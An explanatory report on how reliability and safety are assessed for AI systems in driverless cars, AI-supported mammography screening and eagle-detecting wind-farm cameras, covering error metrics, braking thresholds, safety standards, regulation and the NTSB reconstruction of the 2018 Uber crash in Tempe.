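# Reliability of AI agents in driving, clinical imaging and environmental monitoring

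## From sensor to action in three settings

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, with or without a person approving each one. Its reliability is how consistently it does its job under stated conditions. When an agent uses cameras, medical scans, radar or satellites to choose actions that affect road traffic, patients or protected species, a mistake can injure someone or cause irreversible damage. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Breast-screening programmes use software that scores each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and determines how many radiologists read it, and some wind farms use camera systems that stop a turbine when an eagle flies towards it. There is far more evidence from real use in driving and medical imaging than in environmental monitoring.

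All three systems work in the same basic order. Sensors record data, perception turns the data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead", and a planner chooses an action based on those statements.

### The pipeline

If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres in front of a driverless car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the car has about a second and a half before it covers that distance. Perception has to detect the person in the sensor data and estimate their position and speed. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey of driving software, lists the usual outputs of perception as the class of each object, the drivable area, and the position and velocity of other road users. Prediction then forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds, since the pedestrian may stop or keep walking. The planner picks a trajectory (a path with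 speeds attached), and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle then repeats with new data.

Breast screening uses still images and doesn't require an answer within a second. The X-ray machine takes two views of each breast. Transpara, a commercial program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, searches the four images for tiny calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions. It then combines its findings into suspicious regions, gives each region a score from 1 to 100, and uses a proprietary look-up table to convert the highest score into an exam score from 1 to 10 (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*).

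The planner here is a rule that people wrote. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women, exams that the AI program scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and exams that it scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. In the Swedish hospital group that *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* covers, a woman with a suspicious mammogram gets more X-ray imaging, ultrasound and needle sampling. So the program allocates radiologists' attention, and it affects patients through what the radiologists decide.

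The eagle camera works more like the car. McClure et al. (2018) describe IdentiFlight, a network of camera towers seven to ten metres high. On each tower, eight fixed wide-angle cameras detect moving objects. A stereo camera on a swivelling mount then turns to the object, estimates its distance and photographs it five times a second, and an algorithm classifies it as eagle or non-eagle. According to the trade magazine article *Boulder Imaging Develops System to Protect Endangered Birds* (Vision Systems Design), the system projects the flight path of any bird of a protected species and, if a collision looks likely, messages the wind farm's control network to curtail the turbine.

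The Revelator, an environmental news site, reports that the system decides within 5 seconds of detecting a bird and that the blades slow 30 seconds after the trigger. An eagle flying at 15 metres a second would cover about 500 metres in that time. The camera therefore has to recognise the bird while it is still far away and small in the picture, which is when recognition is hardest.

### What each sensor is bad at

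IdentiFlight uses cameras, and a mammography program uses only X-rays. Driverless cars usually carry several kinds of sensor, because each kind fails in different circumstances.

Cameras capture colour and text, so they can read traffic lights and road signs. But they need external light, do not measure distance directly, and perform worse in rain, grime, ice, glare and darkness. Lidar fires laser beams and times their return, which produces a precise three-dimensional outline by day or night, but no colour. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, says it redesigned its newest lidar to overcome road spray and distortion near highly reflective signs. Radar measures speed directly and works through rain, fog and dust, but its angular resolution is coarse, so it is poor at locating an object's edges exactly or telling whether an echo comes from the road surface or a sign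 above it. (This account of radar comes from *Waymo Perception Stack*, technical notes by an outside writer, kvynlim, and not from a manufacturer.) Waymo's cars also carry microphones, which can often locate a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view, and detailed maps, which the software treats as another input.

Combining a camera with a lidar reduces the chance of missing a pedestrian, but heavy rain weakens both sensors together, so their misses are not independent. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 100, independent misses would coincide only once in 10,000 pedestrians. The true figure lies somewhere between those two numbers, and an engineer has to measure it.

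Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) treats the company's mileage as proof that cameras alone are not enough for driverless operation at scale. The mileage is good evidence that combining cameras with other sensors works, but much weaker evidence about cameras alone, because Waymo's cars also used other sensors on those miles.

### Three designs

The oldest way to build the chain is with separate software modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers can debug, improve and replace each module on its own, and an assessor can check whether an intermediate output such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" was true. The weakness is in how the modules connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, points out that perception teams may optimise detection scores that are "only weakly related to planning".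 If a score counts a parked car behind a fence as much as a child at the kerb, a detector can improve its score without making the car any safer.

An end-to-end design trains one network from sensor to action. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names the two usual training methods. In imitation learning the network copies recorded driving, and in reinforcement learning it receives rewards for good outcomes. In the purest form of the design, the network takes in a camera image, some measurements from the car and a high-level command, and outputs an action without producing a list of objects in between. Other versions also learn to detect objects or estimate depth, which makes their behaviour easier to interpret. Because "end-to-end" now covers all of these, the term gives little indication of whether anyone can inspect a given system.

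Waymo rejects pure end-to-end networks as black boxes and uses an intermediate design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into both a list of objects and embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that carry information from one part of a network to the next. Waymo trains the whole chain together. A separate layer checks each proposed trajectory against requirements including physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. This design restores much of what an assessor loses with a pure end-to-end network, but perhaps not all of it, because the planner also receives the embeddings, which could be wrong even when the object list is correct.

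In the newest design, a vision-language model controls the system. It takes images and text together and outputs text or actions. It can also call tools, such as a detection program that identifies what is in a picture, and use the results to choose its next step. Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, call this delegated perception and warn that turning images into language loses information. If a tool returns "pedestrian near the crossing", the model cannot tell from those words which way the pedestrian was facing. The alternative is to feed the image into the model itself, either through a separate encoder or directly, and the survey finds that systems built this way generally do better.

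The other difficulty is time. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one component takes a snapshot of the surroundings, another plans from it and another acts. If the world changes after the snapshot, the plan may no longer fit. Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so it uses one only to advise the faster system. In its example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, but the model can signal that the car should turn round.

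### Counting errors

An invented example illustrates most of the vocabulary. Of 10,000 women screened, 80 have breast cancer. Screening recalls 64 of those 80 for further tests and clears the other 16. It also recalls 149 women who have no cancer. These numbers are close to the results for the AI-supported group in MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% for that group.

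| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | An alarm with nothing behind it | Each of the 149 healthy women recalled |
| False negative | A real case that the system misses | Each of the 16 women with cancer whom screening cleared |
| Sensitivity | Share of real cases that the system detects | 64 of 80, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of cases without the condition that the system correctly clears | 9,771 of 9,920, or 98.5% |
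| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are real | 64 of 213, or 30% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right | Of 100 detections with a stated confidence of 90%, about 90 are correct |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use | Snow in 1% of the training images and 20% of the images in a new city |

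Seven alarms in ten are false in this example, although the specificity looks almost perfect, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. If only 8 of the 10,000 had cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 4% of alarms would be real. Anyone who quotes a positive predictive value therefore has to say how common the condition was. The trial's percentages describe radiologists working with the program, not the program alone.

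Driving fits this scheme less neatly because specificity requires a count of cases without the condition, and there is no natural way to count the pedestrians absent from an empty stretch of road. Counting false detections per hour or per kilometre is more useful.

People use "calibration" for two different properties. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes Transpara as calibrated so that roughly 10% of exams fall into each exam score. Calibration in this sense is about ranking, so a score of 10 puts an exam in the most suspicious tenth but does not mean that cancer is likely. In the example above, the top tenth would hold about 1,000 women. Even if all 80 cancers were among them, 92% of the women with the highest possible score would not have cancer.

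### Who acts

The same error has different consequences depending on whether a person stands between the system and the action. The standard vocabulary for cars comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), by the intended roles of the human and the system. At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while the human watches the road and remains the driver. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 4 as a system fully responsible for driving within limited service areas, with no need for a human driver. Engineers call the places, weather and other conditions for which such a system is approved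 its operational design domain. Level 5 has no such limits.

Levels in the standard describe the role a person is meant to have, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, not to the car. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was still a Level 2 system in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading because the driver stays fully responsible, and Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The company plans to let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones of its own robotaxi service (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2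 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). If that happens, the same car could operate at Level 4 inside those zones and at Level 2 elsewhere.

Supervised and driverless miles are different kinds of evidence. A crash-free supervised mile depends on both the software and the driver, who may have corrected an error that nobody recorded. Waymo makes this argument against companies that try to improve a driver-assistance product until it needs no driver. Waymo has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but its point about unrecorded corrections is still valid.

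Medicine has no numbered levels of automation, but a similar distinction applies. An assistive system gives its findings to a clinician, who issues the result, while an autonomous system issues the result alone. The same software may be used either way. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, from NICE, the English body that assesses medical technology, notes that Transpara can sort exams under a radiologist's supervision or serve as an independent reader. MASAI was assistive in that at least one radiologist read every exam, but the software's score was also used to decide which women would get no second reader. A programme that let the software clear low-scoring exams by itself would also remove the remaining radiologist, the last person who might notice a false negative.

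### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Accuracy is how often the output is right. Reliability is how consistently the system does its job under stated conditions, and safety is how little harm results. A system can do well on one and badly on another, although people often use the three words interchangeably.

Alström and colleagues ran an experiment that separates accuracy from reliability. They X-rayed an artificial breast containing a lesion that radiologists judged highly suspicious, five times at the machine's normal settings with nothing changed, and ran Transpara on each image. The program found the lesion every time, but its scores ranged from 33 to 56. At half the normal exposure they ranged from 36 to 63. Variation of this size could change what happens to a patient. In an earlier version of the program, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a region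 score of 60 or more produced the top exam score, which in MASAI brought in a second radiologist. The cut-off of 60 may not carry over to the newer version tested here, and the test used one view of one artificial breast, where the program normally uses four views of a real patient. Still, the scores spread across several risk categories, close to the settings where the researchers had expected the steadiest results.

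They also tested the machine at settings well outside clinical practice. With one combination of X-ray tube and filter, at the highest exposure, each extra kilovolt lowered the score by about 2.9 points, although the lesion was the same. They suggest that these images may have differed from those the program was trained on, which would make this distribution shift.

Safety depends on the consequences of errors. When IdentiFlight mistakes a raven for an eagle, the wind farm loses some electricity, but the opposite mistake may kill an eagle. Two versions with the same accuracy could therefore result in very different numbers of bird deaths. A car can behave consistently and still be dangerous, for example if it always fails to recognise people in wheelchairs. A car that stops whenever a detection is uncertain will hit fewer people but may block an ambulance.

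In the MASAI trial, the evidence that AI support improved accuracy was stronger than the evidence that it reduced harm. Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI support, at 80.5% against 73.8%. A measure closer to harm is the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AusDoc reported this in its headline as a 12% cut, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out AI support being worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and it did so for interval cancers.

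## Stating the conditions of use, the tolerable error and the safety case

Assurance starts before testing, when the developer must write down where the system is allowed to act, what harm each kind of error can do and how often each kind is allowed to occur. For example, a report that a driverless car misses one pedestrian in 10,000 is incomplete unless it states whether the count includes rain, dusk or people stepping out from behind parked vans.

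### Where the system may act

The operating conditions come first because every later figure holds only within them. For driverless vehicles in the EU, the manufacturer sets these conditions. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, available on EUR-Lex, requires the vehicle to recognise whether they are met. These conditions include rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. When the vehicle reaches the limits of these conditions, it must slow down and stop in the safest place possible, which the regulation calls a minimal risk manoeuvre.

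The system must therefore be able to detect whether each condition of use is met. A rule such as "no heavy rain" doesn't protect anyone if the car can't tell heavy rain from light rain. "Less than 5 millimetres an hour on the car's rain sensor" is better because an assessor can test it. Narrow conditions make a system's safety easier to defend but also make the system less useful, and a developer who starts with conditions that are too wide may have to narrow them after failures.

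A mammography program needs a similar list, covering the women's ages, the X-ray machines and the exposure settings. Alström and colleagues found that the settings can shift the program's score, so they need to be listed. The list for an eagle camera would include the species, the light and the distance at which the camera must recognise a bird.

### What each error can do

Hazard analysis means working out what happens if the system takes each of its actions when it shouldn't, too late or not at all. A car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind, and one that fails to brake for a real pedestrian may kill them.

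ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic faults, grades each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault matters. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm. The three grades together give a rating from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM" (quality management), for which the standard requires no special safety measures.

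*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table. When all three grades are above zero, their sum determines the rating: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

A broken wire is a fault in this sense. If the camera and software are both working but the software mistakes a crouching child for a bin, there is no such fault, and ISO 26262 is of little help. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component fault, from limits of performance or foreseeable misuse. Under this standard, the developer has to find the conditions that trigger such errors, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a criterion for acceptable risk.

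Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that developers too often treat a QM rating as proof that a perception component cannot hurt anyone. In their example, a Level 2 feature lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. While the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, the perception component wrongly places it on the motorway, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car steers out of its lane into another vehicle.

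They grade this event S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, which gives a QM rating. The reason given in their hazard table is that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is allowed. However, the first screening under ISO 21448 ignores exposure, and any event with severity and controllability above zero needs a further assessment of the remaining risk. This event therefore needs that assessment despite its QM rating.

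The example is constructed, and the paper assumes that the risk is too high instead of measuring it, so it can't show how often QM components cause crashes. The gap between the two standards is still real, because it follows from their rules. The driver is also a weak safeguard here, since a person who sees the car offer hands-off driving has some reason to believe that the road is suitable. A driverless car has no driver to correct the error. If that raised controllability to C3, the total would be 7 and the event would be rated A.

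### The threshold for acting

Perception systems rarely detect a pedestrian with certainty, so the planner needs a rule for how likely a pedestrian must be before it brakes. The rule depends on the different harms of failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking when there is none.

Let p be the probability that the pedestrian is real. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here braking for nothing, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, here failing to brake for a person. Count both as the extra cost over doing the right thing. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and driving on has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The car should brake when driving on costs more:

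p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real pedestrian is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

The 1% threshold describes the least certain case in which the car brakes. At exactly 1%, the car brakes for nothing 99 times for every real person, which sounds far too cautious. But a person in plain view should score far above 1%, so with a good detector, a much smaller share of all braking will be for nothing.

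The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the detector gives a 0.5% probability of a pedestrian in situations where one is present 2% of the time. The car drives on, with an expected loss of 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, when the expected loss from braking would have been 0.98.

It also assumes only two options, but a car can usually slow down as well. Suppose that slowing does a tenth as much harm as braking when nobody is there, and halves the harm of carrying on when somebody is. By the same arithmetic, the car should carry on when the probability that somebody is there is below about 0.2%, slow down between 0.2% and 1.8%, and brake above that.

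The ratio of 99 is a judgement that no measurement can supply. It reflects how much inconvenience and how many rear-end collisions to accept in order to save a pedestrian's life, and the people who are inconvenienced or hit from behind are not the pedestrians being protected. Developers who never write down a ratio still set one when they choose a braking threshold. If the car brakes only when the probability that a person is in the way exceeds 50%, its developer has treated hitting a person as no worse than stopping unnecessarily. A threshold of 10% implies that hitting a person is nine times worse.

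### Choosing a safety target

An ideal threshold gives the best performance a given detector can achieve, but a car with a poor detector will still hit people. The developer also needs to set a tolerable level of overall harm.

The simplest target is to be as safe as the average human driver, and crash statistics give a rough estimate of that level. The argument for this target is that a system only slightly safer than average would already save lives if it replaced average driving, so more people would die while waiting for a better one. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober driver who switches to a car of average safety may therefore be less safe, and so may others on the road.

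The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected on other grounds in its feedback on draft EU rules. The EU wants to halve road deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030, and the ETSC argued that a target equal to recent accident rates would only continue the status quo. It asked for a stricter target that counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

The new UN rules on automated driving use a second target, requiring the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This target is close to what the law already expects of people, and it excludes drunk drivers from the comparison. But no country publishes crash statistics for careful drivers as a group, so someone has to decide how well such a driver would have handled a given situation.

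The EU regulation avoids part of this problem by specifying situations directly. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to impact at the current closing speed is longer than

v / (2b) + r + s / 2

where v is the closing speed, b the car's maximum braking (6 metres per second squared), r the delay before it starts to brake (0.1 seconds) and s the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). The first term is the time needed to shed the closing speed, and the other two allow for the delays. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour, the result is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

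The tenth of a second is a machine's reaction time. Elsewhere the same regulation allows approaching traffic 1.5 seconds to react, and using that figure in the formula would give 3.04 seconds. A car that took 1.5 seconds to react would fail the rule, however careful it was. This seems right, because a machine that can react faster than a person should not be excused when it doesn't.

A third possibility is an absolute rate. In a footnote, the EU regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as an indicative figure for bringing such vehicles to market. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would take 1,000 days to reach ten million hours. A fixed number is hard to reinterpret after the results come in. But this one still depends partly on human driving, because the footnote derives it from current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

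A limit expressed per hour allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. One death in ten million hours is one in 500 million kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour, but one in 150 million for a shuttle that averages 15 kilometres an hour, which is more than three times as many deaths over the same distance. The regulation allows manufacturers to use other metrics if they can justify them.

ISO 21448 also leaves the choice open. The principles that Abbaspour and colleagues list for it include that the new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, that its benefits should outweigh the risks it introduces, and that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. The last principle goes further than a fixed target because it requires a developer who has met the target to still make an inexpensive improvement that would save lives.

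Whatever the target, a single overall figure can hide poor performance in particular situations. A car could do better than careful drivers on average because it never speeds, yet be worse than they are at spotting cyclists in the dark. The developer therefore has to set a target for each situation and test the system against each one.

### From target to requirement

For components that use AI, the guidance on this step is ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It asks the developer to start with an assurance argument and a set of safety requirements for the AI system, and to link each requirement to a requirement on the data, so that a demand for reliability at night leads to a demand for night-time images. Testing follows, then monitoring in use. If the developer changes the AI system, it needs fresh approval before it goes back into operation. (Medical devices have their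 own rules for updates.)

Abbaspour and colleagues apply the method to their motorway example. The component that classifies whether the car is on an approved road must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving. It must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score drops below 0.80, the system must request a driver takeover and a reduction in speed within 100 milliseconds. The example target for the whole feature is at most one undesired event per million kilometres.

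The paper offers these numbers as a proof of concept, and they are hard to reconcile. Five scores a second add up to 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time, but the other half of the requirement allows only one. An accuracy figure therefore means little until the developer defines what counts as one attempt.

The stricter limit may also be too loose. At 100 kilometres an hour, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The feature would meet its target only if no more than one in a thousand of these errors led to an undesired event, and somebody would have to show that. The paper includes a way for developers to catch this problem by measuring the risk, comparing it with the target and tightening the requirements until the risk meets the target.

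### The safety case

A safety case brings all of this into one document. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products including driverless cars, is built around the safety case. The standard lists the subjects a safety case must cover and calls for independent assessment, but it does not set a pass mark for driving performance or prescribe a design.

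In the safety case for a hypothetical driverless taxi, the main claim is that, in one named district and in no more than light rain, the taxi is at least as safe for pedestrians as a competent and careful driver. Three smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi brakes in time for people crossing | Camera and lidar cover each other's weaknesses, and the taxi brakes at a probability of 1% | 4,000 staged crossings | Only 12 involved a wheelchair |
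| It stops when the rain gets too heavy | A rain sensor triggers the fallback | Track tests at six intensities of rain | A cloudburst may arrive faster than the sensor responds |
| The developer finds out about errors in use | Staff review every collision and every hard stop | A trial run of the review process | A near miss in which the taxi never braked leaves no record |

The last column, which lists doubts about the safety case, is the easiest to leave out. Safety engineers call these doubts defeaters. The cloudburst is a reason to think that a claim is false. The wheelchair entry concerns weak evidence, because 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of one in five. A defeater can also concern the reasoning. For example, rain weakens camera and lidar together, so the word "cover" in the first row may be wrong.

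Each doubt needs a recorded outcome and a named person to deal with it. The developer can collect more evidence, narrow the operating conditions, or accept the remaining risk and write down why. Unresolved doubts stay in the document, where an assessor can see them.

The main objection to safety cases is that developers write them to confirm what they already believe. An engineer whose job is to argue that the taxi is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a long document full of test results can make a weak argument look strong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

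Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long raised this objection. Her hazard analysis method, STPA, works in the opposite direction. It starts with unsafe control actions and searches for ways they could occur. A developer can use it to find the doubts before writing the argument.

The usual reply to the objection is independent assessment. Under the EU regulation, the approval authority or its technical service uses spot checks and tests to verify that the manufacturer's safety argument meets the requirements and that the manufacturer built what the documents describe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) analyses a UN draft that requires periodic independent audits, inside and outside the company, and lets authorities demand extra tests. In the United States, NHTSA has proposed a voluntary programme that would ask applicants for independent assessments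 of their safety processes, according to NTEA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*.

This only partly answers the objection. An outsider has less motive to believe the conclusion, but usually works from documents the developer selected, and a spot check can miss what the developer missed. An audit of a company's safety processes is even weaker evidence, since a company can follow a good process and still build a bad detector. Assessment is most useful when the assessor can choose the tests, see the raw results and add doubts to the record.

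### What regulators require before approval

Since 2022, the EU has approved driverless vehicles for certain uses after an authority has assessed the safety argument, audited the manufacturer and tested the vehicle. It has also limited registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted on 3 March 2026, sets out technical requirements so that the limit can be lifted, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres an hour.

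The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules take two forms, one of which is a UN Regulation that binds the countries that apply it. The EU, Japan and South Korea belong to the agreement behind this regulation, No. 185, which is not yet in force. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the agreement's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

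The other form is a global technical regulation, a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations.

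Both UN texts require a safety case, a company-wide safety management system, and monitoring after release. The template sets no numerical threshold for safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these three requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach therefore depends heavily on the quality of the safety case and on whoever checks it.

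Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers. The government has since drafted a Statement of Safety Principles to guide the authorisation and monitoring of vehicles. It was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport-technology association ITS UK supported it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria beyond crashes for consenting to passenger services in the capital, including congestion, accessibility and how the cars deal with emergency services.

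The United States requires the least before a vehicle goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and in May 2026 none of those standards covered the safety of automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. A driverless taxi built on an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, can therefore reach the road without federal approval of its driving software. Permission to operate depends on state rules, which differ.

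A vehicle without the usual controls may need a federal exemption. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first one for commercial use in July 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Neither the exemption nor the proposal sets a standard for how well the software must drive. NHTSA planned to start consulting in October 2026 on how to assess the software's driving.

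## Tracing how a perception error becomes a wrong action

If a driverless car mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry, it will probably still drive correctly, because it has to go round either one, but if it mistakes a crossing pedestrian for a parked bicycle, it may hit them. The number of perception errors is therefore a poor guide to danger unless we also know how the planner responds to each one.

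### How each kind of error affects the planner

When perception misses an object, the planner treats the space as empty. How long the object goes undetected can matter more than the overall detection rate. Suppose two detectors process ten frames a second and each finds a pedestrian in 80% of frames. The first misses the pedestrian in random frames, so each gap in detection lasts an eighth of a second on average, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.7 metres in that time. The second detector's gaps last two seconds on average, and the car covers 28 metres.

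Misclassifying an object mainly affects the prediction of how it will move. Software often predicts that a vehicle will stay in its lane but allows for a pedestrian walking across the lane. The mistake is harmless if the car would stop for either.

A position error can wrongly place a cyclist inside or outside the car's lane. Speed estimates are more sensitive to error, because software often calculates them from successive positions. If each measured position is off by about 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two frames a tenth of a second apart is off by about 1.4 metres per second, which is walking pace. Over a full second, the error falls to about 0.14 metres per second, so the car needs a history of each object's positions, which engineers call a track.

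When the software loses an object's track, it may still detect the object in every frame, so a score computed frame by frame will not show the error. But the planner no longer has an estimate of the object's speed and may treat the object as stationary.

Delay makes all the planner's information out of date. At 50 kilometres an hour, a delay of 0.3 seconds puts every stationary obstacle ahead about four metres closer than the planner assumes. Software can correct for a known, constant delay by projecting objects' positions forward in time, but not for a delay it doesn't measure.

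The cost-based threshold for braking relies on calibrated probabilities, so misplaced confidence can make it unreliable. Misplaced confidence can also affect how much room the car gives others. The car may pass too close to another if its software puts too much confidence in the predicted path of that vehicle, or swerve or stop needlessly if it puts too little.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crossing at that point.

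The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), except for the last row, which comes from its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
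|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Nowhere or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |

The car first detected her from about 110 metres away and reported no sensor failure. The changing classes disrupted its predictions of her path because the software stopped using an object's track to predict its path whenever the object's class changed. Without a track, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software also applied the usual goal for that class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow the lane. The table shows no point at which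 it predicted that she would cross.

According to the NTSB, the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crossings, but if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, it could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive summarised the finding less specifically, as a car that wasn't programmed to react to jaywalkers.

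Late in the sequence, the car still had time to stop. Uber limited the software to braking at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and to increasing the braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At the speed it was travelling, it covered that distance in 2.1 seconds, so a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been early enough.

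At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round an object it treated as stationary. According to the newsletter article *Blind Spot*, it then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to act in the meantime, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. After that second, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation the software was designed to sound an alert and slow gently, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

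The operator had been watching a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019). She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against complacency. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

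Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its class changes, and to brake even when a collision is unavoidable. Fortune reports that the company told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate for the crash that prompted the changes, so it is weak evidence about how the car would respond to other pedestrians.

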